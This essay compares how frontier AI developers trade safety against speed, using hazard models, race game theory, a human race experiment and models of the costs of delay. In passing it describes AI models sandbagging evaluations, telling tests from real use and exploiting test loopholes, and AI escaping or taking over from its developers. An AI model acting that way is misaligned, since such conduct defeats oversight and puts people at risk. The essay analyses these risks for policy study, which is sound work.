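# Sprint, safety case or open coalition: how AI developers trade safety against speed

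## What are the three postures, and on what are they compared?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and each has to decide how fast to build a stronger one. Moving fast attracts customers and investors and protects a company's lead, which is how far ahead of its nearest rival it is in time. It also leaves less time to find out whether a system does what its makers intended, or how much it would help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. The worst outcome under discussion is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

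A developer's posture is its standing policy on how fast to advance, on what conditions, and with whom. The sprint, the safety case and the open coalition cover most such policies. The three differ in what the developer maximises, what would make it stop, and who else has a say.

### Sprint, safety case, open coalition

A developer that sprints goes as fast as money, chips and staff allow. It maximises its own progress and its chance of arriving first. It sets no stopping condition in advance, and stops when one of those inputs runs out, a law forces it to, or something goes so wrong that its managers or customers are no longer willing to go on. Investors and customers have a say through their money, and governments have a say where they have passed a law.

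A company can sprint and still spend on safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company at "full speed" that puts half of its computing power into making AI more capable, 5 percent into safety research, and the rest into serving customers. This counts as a sprint because nothing the company learns from its safety research can delay its work on making AI more capable.

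A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes the idea from aviation and nuclear power, where such documents are routine. A developer that adopts this posture does not go ahead without a safety case. It still wants progress, but only as much as the argument can support, and it stops when the argument fails, for instance because a test finds behaviour that the case had ruled out. Whoever judges the case has a say in whether the developer goes ahead. In the weak version, the company's own staff judge it. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and policy proposals, proposes a stronger version. Outside assessors with the access of an employee would estimate the existential risk each company runs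 (roughly, the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment). The government would then cap that risk, at 1 percent a month in the group's example.

In an open coalition, developers or states share findings, control or a common limit on speed, and new members can join. The members maximise their joint result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, explains why this changes behaviour. When every company is bound to the same speed, some member wins the commercial prize whatever that speed is, so going faster no longer takes anything from a rival. Each member stops when the members have agreed to stop, so its competitors have a say in the timing. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes the idea about as far as anyone has. In its scenario, which is a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence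 from 2030 to 2040. The plan would also have developers work in the open. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, lists total research transparency among the plan's four principles.

The three postures are ideal types, and few companies use the names. A company can easily combine them, because speed, conditions and partners are separate choices. Anthropic combines elements of all three. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a reason to move fast in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that the company can pull the industry towards safer practice with more force when it leads. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. The company has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, and Amodei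 asks for legislation that would set speed limits for everyone. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, is harsher about this combination in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), where he argues that Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, and that rivals copy both races. The two disagree about which part of Anthropic's approach would give way if the parts conflicted, and a published plan rarely settles that in advance.

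### Funding, progress, risk and legitimacy

Four quantities make the postures comparable, and they get harder to observe as one goes down the list.

Funding is the money and computing power available to a developer. Signs of it include revenue, investment rounds and spending on data centres. Private companies publish only selected figures, but large stocks of chips are hard to hide. Gan points to research on detecting and monitoring them, and on distinguishing chips that train models from those that serve customers. This distinction matters because a developer's own research and its paying customers compete for the same machines.

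Capability progress is the rate at which the systems get better, usually judged by test scores. The AI Futures Project suggests a single measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools the results of many tests, with some tests kept private so that companies cannot train for them. A company's best system may be unreleased, so auditors would need access to it. A company under a speed limit would also have a motive to make its models underperform. The group thinks auditors could catch this, for example by training a suspect model further on the tested tasks. Scores are also harder to trust because models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts.

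Risk cannot be measured directly, so observers rely on incidents, the results of dangerous-capability tests, and the judgement of people who know the systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed American federal framework, reports that reviewers found no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, AI systems that improve themselves, or even AI help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but if it waits for better data, the harm may happen first. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. A catastrophe that can happen only once will never have a track record, so every probability given for one, including those below, is somebody's judgement written as a number.

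A decision-maker has legitimacy when the people affected accept that it has the right to decide and does so by fair means. Opinion polls, public consultations, votes and court challenges are all evidence about legitimacy. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), an early source, combined a public consultation with a survey of 166 experts on 98 statements. The experts generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments alone should set the thresholds at which a system counts as too dangerous. This is indirect evidence, since experts' views on who should decide may differ from what the affected public will accept.

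### How a small monthly risk adds up

The usual unit for comparing postures on risk is the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not occurred yet. Hazards add up over time. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month accumulates to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because the catastrophe can occur in a later month only if it did not occur in an earlier one.

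The gap between the sum and the probability widens at higher levels. The AI Futures Project considers a case where the frontier goes at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. It supposes that this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. That probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, or nearly 8 percent a month on average.

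Hazards also add up across companies. If three developers each run a hazard of 1 percent a month, the total over a year is 0.36, which gives a probability of about 30 percent, though each developer could truthfully report its own as 11 percent. The AI Governance Initiative at Oxford (AIGI, 2025) raised this problem after a meeting on risk tiers, noting that scholars tend to examine companies one at a time, while society accepts the risk from all of them together.

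### Two sources of danger, and why slowing down can cut either way

Most of this literature now uses a distinction between state risk and step risk that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in 2014. State risk comes from being in a dangerous situation and grows with the time spent there. Step risk comes from moving into a new situation. Keeping a capable AI system in use carries state risk, because every month it has more chances to act against its developers' intentions or escape their control. Training a stronger model carries step risk, because nobody yet knows what properties it will have.

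Gan puts the two into one formula:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

Both kinds of hazard depend on how capable the systems are. The pace is the capability gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which consists of methods for aligning models with their developers' intentions, examining their internal workings, and testing them. Raising S by about 0.69 halves the hazard at any given capability and pace.

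If the developer slows down, the same capability gains take more months, so more state hazard builds up while the total step hazard stays the same. A complete pause stops the steps but leaves the existing systems running. On these two terms alone, taking longer to reach the same capabilities can only add danger. Delay can help only through S, if the extra months produce enough knowledge to outweigh the extra exposure.

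Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's systems carry a state hazard of 1 percent a month, and that reaching its next milestone adds a total step hazard of 0.12, spread evenly along the way. The company can take 12 months or 24 to get there.

| Effect of safety research on the hazard | Probability of catastrophe, 12-month climb | Probability of catastrophe, 24-month climb |
|---|---|---|
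| None | 21.3% | 30.2% |
| Halves it every 12 months | 15.9% | 17.7% |
| Halves it every 6 months | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| Halves it every 3 months | 7.8% | 6.3% |

Safety research lowers the risk at both speeds, but it has to be fairly productive before the slow climb is safer than the fast one. In the second row, the company does useful safety work and takes twice as long, but still ends up worse off.

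The example favors speed in one respect, because its systems get no more dangerous as they improve. Gan assumes that they do, which puts most of the hazard near the milestone, where accumulated knowledge protects most, and makes delay worthwhile sooner. The table also counts risk only up to the milestone. Gan's calculation does the same, on the assumption that an AI still under control by then can help keep its successors safe. Anyone who doubts that would also need to count the risk in the months after the milestone.

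The model's results therefore depend heavily on how productive safety research is, and Gan concedes that nobody has measured this in units of hazard. In the baseline calibration, a year of safety research at the usual 5 percent of computing power cuts all later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Gan fitted that figure to the AI Futures Project's judgements. If safety research has no effect, slower development adds risk at every speed in the model, and companies would not choose to slow down, whether racing or under a common rule.

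The most general argument against slowing comes from growth economics. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) first assume that the risk of catastrophe at any moment depends only on the level of technology. A society that grows faster then spends less time at each dangerous level. One that stops at a dangerous level faces the same risk forever, so catastrophe is eventually certain. According to the abstract of a later version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

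That is a serious point against permanent stagnation. It is a weaker defence of sprinting at the AI frontier, because the result holds for an acceleration of all technologies together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which danger rises with technology while protective tools and policies improve at a pace that doesn't depend on it. A large enough acceleration then reduces the chance of long-run survival from positive to zero. A developer who advances capability while safety work and law keep their old pace seems closer to this counterexample than to the case the theorem covers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the effect of speed on step risk ambiguous. If each experiment carries a fixed danger, as Gan's formula assumes, running it earlier doesn't change the risk. If hurried or crowded experiments are more dangerous, speed itself adds risk and the table above understates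 the case for delay.

Waiting has another drawback, unrelated to AI systems already in use. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) counts the other dangers that accumulate while the world waits for advanced AI, from asteroids to other risky technologies. Bostrom thought these dangers were small compared with the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes on his book. For natural disasters, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of less than one in 870,000 a year, far below 1 percent a month. Bostrom was surely right about those, but the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics are harder to dismiss.

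### Why automated AI research makes the choice more pressing

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the research that produces the next AI systems. Each better model then shortens the wait for the next, leaving developers less time to reconsider their approach. In Gan's calibration, an 18-month run at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and about 3 to cover the rest. Gan assumes that those last 3 months carry three quarters of the hazard. If that is even roughly right, a developer who sprints until the danger is plain will have only weeks to change posture. A month of delay is also worth more late than early, partly because the stronger systems of the late stage can help with safety work, according to the AI Futures Project. Amodei (2026) argues similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 made little sense because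 the models of the day were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones, whereas today's models can teach a great deal. He believes that the acceleration began around the summer of 2026. In February of that year, Bengio and colleagues had treated a dramatic speed-up as one plausible course to 2030, alongside a plateau and steady progress. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that capability could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It adds that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to pace the whole frontier do not yet exist.

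## Why do developers who fear the risk still race?

A company can believe that the whole industry is moving too fast and still refuse to slow down alone. Game theory has two explanations for this. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In a stag hunt, a developer races only because it expects its rival to race. A stag hunt is much easier to escape, because each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

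### The prisoner's dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind. The race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Each cell of the table lists the developer's payoff first and its rival's second. The numbers show only how each side ranks the outcomes.

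| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Developer races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race if racing gives it a higher payoff whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the developer gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

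Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, defended something close to this reading in 2024. He thought any arms-control deal on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because either side could break out of it and gain a decisive advantage. That year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) also expects a prisoner's dilemma unless someone intervenes to change the incentives.

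### How a belief about danger changes the game

The table above leaves out the possibility that the winner loses control of its own AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay by a philosophy teacher, adds it. The payoff is W for winning with an AI that stays under control, −W for losing to a rival's controlled AI, and −D for both sides in a catastrophe. Whoever builds the AI loses control of it with probability q. If nobody builds it, both sides get 0.

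A developer that races alone then has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD, which is positive only if q is below W / (W + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it.

Suppose that winning is worth 10 and catastrophe costs 90, which puts the crossover at 10 percent. If the developer thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, racing alone is worth 5 and it will want to race against a rival that holds back. At 20 percent, the payoffs look like this:

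| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **Developer races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

A developer now does best to hold back if its rival does, because racing alone would lower its payoff from 0 to −10. If the rival races, racing is still the better choice, since it yields −18 rather than −26. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone, and who go after the rabbit if they doubt that the others will turn up.

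Which game developers are playing therefore depends on how dangerous they believe winning would be for them, compared with what it would be worth. The commentator Hunter Ash claims that restraint makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. He points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so the loser never gets to retaliate. In the formula, the crossover is 50 percent for someone who thinks a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good. The essay's example of 10 percent assumes that it is nine times as bad. Much of the disagreement is therefore about values. Most people would surely think extinction is far worse than any victory is good, but a commenter on the essay observes that a leader who expects superintelligence to save him from ageing might not.

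The essay argues that the developers' own risk estimates should make cooperation possible, because Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Those estimates favor cooperation only if developers also weigh catastrophe heavily enough, and nobody has published how heavily they weigh it. The essay credits the researcher Katja Grace with arguing for years against treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and Zvi Mowshowitz with doing so more recently.

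Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come close to a stag hunt in a different way. They first lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because a race would raise several risks at once, including nuclear war. This change alone doesn't remove the incentive to race, since a developer whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. They then lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because they doubt that it could use AGI to dominate its rivals. Rivals only slightly behind might still be able to defend themselves, steal the model or sabotage the data centres. A lone racer now does exactly as well as a developer that holds back alongside its rival. They conclude that racing no longer dominates, which is true in the strict sense. But with these payoffs racing still never does worse than holding back, so a developer with any doubt about its rival would race. The lone racer's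 payoff has to fall below 3 before a developer does better by holding back when its rival does.

Even in a clear stag hunt, holding back is the better bet only if a developer is confident enough that its rival will too. With the numbers in the second table, it needs to be at least 44 percent sure. If the chance of catastrophe is 11 percent, just above the crossover, it needs to be about 90 percent sure. Fear of the rival also raises the confidence required. If the harm from losing were 50 instead of 10, the game at a 20 percent chance of catastrophe would still be a stag hunt, but the developer would need to be 71 percent sure. Someone who takes the danger seriously and distrusts a foreign government can therefore end up racing without any mistake in logic.

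Once the rival is racing, fear of catastrophe no longer deters a developer from racing too. In the second table, the expected loss from catastrophe is 18 whether or not the developer joins in, so it cancels out and only the fear of losing affects the choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this cancellation central to its account of the AGI race. The same cancellation could lead governments to take very large risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid lagging behind a rival.

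The cancellation holds only if a second racer adds no danger. If joining the race raised the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 30 percent, the developer would get −27 by racing and −26 by holding back, so it should stay out even though its rival is racing. The argument that "they would build it anyway" therefore justifies racing only when the developer's own entry adds little danger.

### How much safety a leader can afford

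A new developer joining the race makes things worse if it pushes everyone to take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) offers the best-known model of this. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

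A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by an amount Δ. This lead is in units of capability rather than time. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

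- It can stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower expects s(1 − e).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI then works with roughly that probability, so it expects about s − Δ.

Overtaking is worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without making overtaking worthwhile, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

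With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower would expect a payoff of 0.3 from staying behind and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake. With a lead of 0.4 and the same enmity, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, which lowers the chance of disaster to 20 percent. A lead of 0.5 or more would allow complete safety. The leader wins in all these cases, but a larger lead lets it take more care.

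The table uses the paper's formulas to show how the chance of disaster in the same model changes with more teams and more information. The figures are for capability ranging from 0 to 1, which makes differences in skill matter about as much as differences in precautions.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
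| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger in every row of the table. The reason is easiest to see when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that slightly trims its precautions gains the same extra chance of winning however many rivals it has. But it bears the added risk of its own carelessness only if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n with n equal teams. Each team therefore has less reason to be careful as the field grows. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a crowded field. With capability ranging up to 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams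 to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

The more surprising finding is that teams are safest when they know nothing. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, while a team without that knowledge chooses for the average case. This seems to count against asking developers to share what they know. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share more when skill counts for little and enmity is low, and to keep their knowledge private when skill counts for more or enmity is higher. Their caveat that such secrecy can get in the way of trust and make agreements harder to reach appears only in a footnote, but it deserves more weight.

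The model leaves out agreements, and rivals need information about each other to check that an agreement is being kept. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in Gan's summary, find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The top row of the table is also much less relevant now. In 2013 it was reasonable to assume that teams didn't know their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but developers now test their own models and their rivals' on the same public benchmarks. That leaves the lower two rows, where knowing about rivals makes no difference at an enmity of 1 and lowers the risk at 0.5. If skill matters more, knowing about rivals can raise the risk. With capability ranging up to 2, two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 33 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they know their rival's too.

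### What people did in an experimental race

Teams in these models calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in a similar position. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

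In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

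| Maximum setback risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Stable outcomes if players can only be always Safe or always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | Both Unsafe |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | Both Safe, or both Unsafe |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | Both Safe, or both Unsafe |

On that simplified view, the two riskier versions were stag hunts, and participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. But the simplification leaves out a temptation. Against someone who always plays Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once, play Safe from then on, and win the whole prize by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that single Unsafe choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

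The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90 percent played no safer than those facing 60 percent; the difference was about 0.03 standard deviations. Participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe play either. The group with a 10 percent maximum did play Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, with corrected p-values just under 0.05. But this comparison is weaker than a properly randomised one, because the researchers added the group after seeing early results, and 69 percent of its members were South African, against 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

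The findings that gave the paper its title came from exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern was imitation. In the simpler statistical models, the odds that a participant would play Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Falling behind had a less certain effect. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in one full model (p = 0.048). In the other, which left out the participant's first move, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). After a participant had played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more inclined to play Unsafe again. These results are too weak to support the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development, and a title about people copying a rival's risk-taking would be fairer.

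AI companies are in a very different position from the players in this experiment. The players were individuals with a few pounds at stake, while a company has a board, investors, regulators and several rivals. Every group also faced the same competition, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without a rival. The largest difference is who gets hurt. In the game, only a winner could suffer a setback, so losing was safe. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that when the maximum risk is 90 percent, deliberately staying half a step behind an Unsafe opponent is the better strategy. Losing would not protect a company in a race to an uncontrollable AI. The imitation seems the result most likely to carry over, since other researchers have found that many people copy their opponent's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

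### What happens when more firms share the industry

Companies also have limited computing power, and a chip being used to speed up the next model cannot run a safety experiment at the same time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival.

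In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads each firm to devote a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This agrees with the effect of adding teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and it goes against the usual presumption that competition serves the public. In practice, however, a new entrant usually brings its own investors, so total resources grow too.

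The number of firms also determines whether more resources raise or lower the chance of catastrophe. More resources always bring AGI closer, but in a market with few firms they can make catastrophe less likely, because each firm can invest resources in safety as well as speed. Above a critical number of firms, more resources make catastrophe more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms less safe and one with many firms safer.

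Above the same critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is the same cancellation as in the stag hunt, but across a whole industry, and Gan's calibrated model is meant to estimate how much it adds to the speed of a race. It would explain why the head of an AI company can warn about extinction while ordering more chips. It also gives such a company a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. In the model, a single firm can sometimes help by credibly committing to a slower, safer course, because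 its rivals' best response is then to slow down too.

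## What is the case for sprinting, and where is it weak?

In the models above, developers race because they fear one another, and most would be better off if everyone slowed down. Defenders of speed give better reasons for it, arguing that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, that it matters enormously who does, and that every year of delay also harms people.

In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) calls people "sprinters" if they expect AGI soon and believe that the first country to get it will gain an enduring advantage. He counts Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among them. Webster prefers a slower strategy of adopting AI sector by sector, but he concedes that recent advances have consistently exceeded experts' forecasts. His label describes a belief about AGI rather than a company's policy, so a sprinter can still want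 speed limits, as Amodei now does.

### Who should get there first

The argument for sprinting with the most political support is that a hostile state might otherwise develop advanced AI first. In a 2024 essay that *The Hopium Wars* quotes at length, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up quickly while denying its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its rivals did better by joining than by competing. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Altman has also said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

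Companies make a similar argument about one another, saying it is better for a careful developer to lead than a careless one. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he claims that Anthropic can pull the industry towards safer practice by leading it.

Both arguments work only if the winner can stop whoever comes next, because a careful winner protects nobody if a careless rival builds the same thing six months later. Bostrom calls that degree of superiority a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough, since a country at step 30 of AI development might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Theft could easily keep a lead small. Observers generally rate AI companies' computer security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means resisting the best-resourced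 state attackers.

Supporters of sprinting can answer that automated AI research would turn a small lead into a huge one before anybody could react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this acceleration would also make it more likely that no human controlled the leading systems, and then no country would have the advantage. Their reply won't persuade someone who is confident of controlling those systems.

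*The Hopium Wars*, by the head of an AI safety research group at MIT, takes the same doubt further. It calls the contest a suicide race, because both sides lose if either builds an AGI that nobody can control, and it expects AGI to come before the means of control. It proposes developing AI tools that people can control at full speed, and holding back AGI until its makers can give quantitative safety guarantees. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the two camps really disagree about whether losing control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter guessed that Amodei puts the chance of the first at 5 to 25 percent, and of the second at 50 to 75 percent if nobody intervenes. Someone with those odds could reasonably favour speed. But even then it matters that a dictatorship might eventually fall, while humanity could not recover from extinction.

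According to Webster, a serious sprint would also require the United States to put AGI ahead of every other long-term investment in national security, and perhaps to scrap its next fighter aircraft or attack submarine. If AGI then failed to appear, the country would have lost hundreds of billions of dollars, and China could cement its industrial dominance.

### What delay costs people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

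Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everybody at once, a launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97.1 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, x would have to be below 33.3 percent.

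These figures compare launching now with never launching. A developer can also launch later, after more safety work, which makes the break-even risk much lower. In Bostrom's basic model, 2.5 percent of people die each year until the launch. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is 50 percent, waiting a year lowers it by 5 points. Deaths during that year offset about 1.25 points of the gain, because 2.5 percent of people die and half of them would have survived a launch, so waiting is better. If the risk is 10 percent, the gain is 1 point and the loss is 2.25, so launching is better. The gain and the loss balance at a risk of about 19 percent.

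So years of delay can be the best choice even if the calculation counts only people now alive. With that rate of safety progress and a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is 9.4 years. With a starting risk of 5 percent, it is best to launch immediately.

The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. The model's figure is 2.5 percent because it spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people alive today are still far from old age. With the actual death rate, the balance in the example falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

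Bostrom leaves out future generations, and says that anyone looking for the best launch date all things considered would need to count more than he does. He adds that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. For many cases, he sums up the best strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly, then pause briefly before putting it into full use.

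Delay means slower growth as well as more deaths. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal publication 2024), Jones asks what one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for AI that raised economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with γ, which is higher when the value falls faster.

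| γ | Acceptable risk if AI only raises growth | Acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption would by itself raise the acceptable risk only to 7.1 or 2.6 percent. Longer life raises it much more, because people do not tire of extra years as they do of extra spending. The case for speed therefore depends mainly on medical advances, and it weakens if ordinary research or narrower AI can deliver much of the same benefit.

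The results also depend heavily on the assumed risk. In a simpler version of the model, the risk continues for as long as society uses the AI. With a γ of 1 and a risk of 1 percent a year, it is best to use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2 percent a year, it is best never to start. Starting is worthwhile only if the ratio of extra growth to risk is higher than the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, which is about six in the United States. Doubling the risk cuts the ratio from 10 to 5. Jones describes both risk figures as made up.

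Jones compares using AI with not using it, and notes that waiting until the risk can be lowered may be best. Houlden's extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of a pause. The version corrected in August 2025, which fixes an error in the original code, finds that pausing is optimal in some cases. A high acceptable risk is a reason to build advanced AI at some point, but it doesn't show that anyone should hurry.

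### How much safety a short lead buys

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that moving fast now makes caution possible later. A country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it, using the time for extra alignment work when the danger was greatest. On this view, a developer that is three months ahead can pause for safety work for up to three months before its rival catches up.

The table shows what three months would achieve in Bostrom's basic model, starting from a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times, and the remaining risks follow from the rates of safety progress.

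| Share of remaining risk that safety work removes in a year | Best wait | Risk after the best wait | Risk after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 months | 18.6% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% | 11.2% |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 0.5% | 6.3% |

Three months makes a large difference only if safety research is extraordinarily productive. If a year's work halves the risk, which would be impressive, using the whole three-month lead for safety research reduces the risk from 20 percent to 16.8 percent. Gan's calibration similarly implies that three months of safety research at the usual level of effort would reduce the later hazard by about 23 percent.

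A developer would also be unwise to plan on using up its entire lead. It has to guess how far behind its rival is, and one successful theft could wipe out the lead overnight. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that uses up its lead tempts the follower to cut its own precautions in order to overtake.

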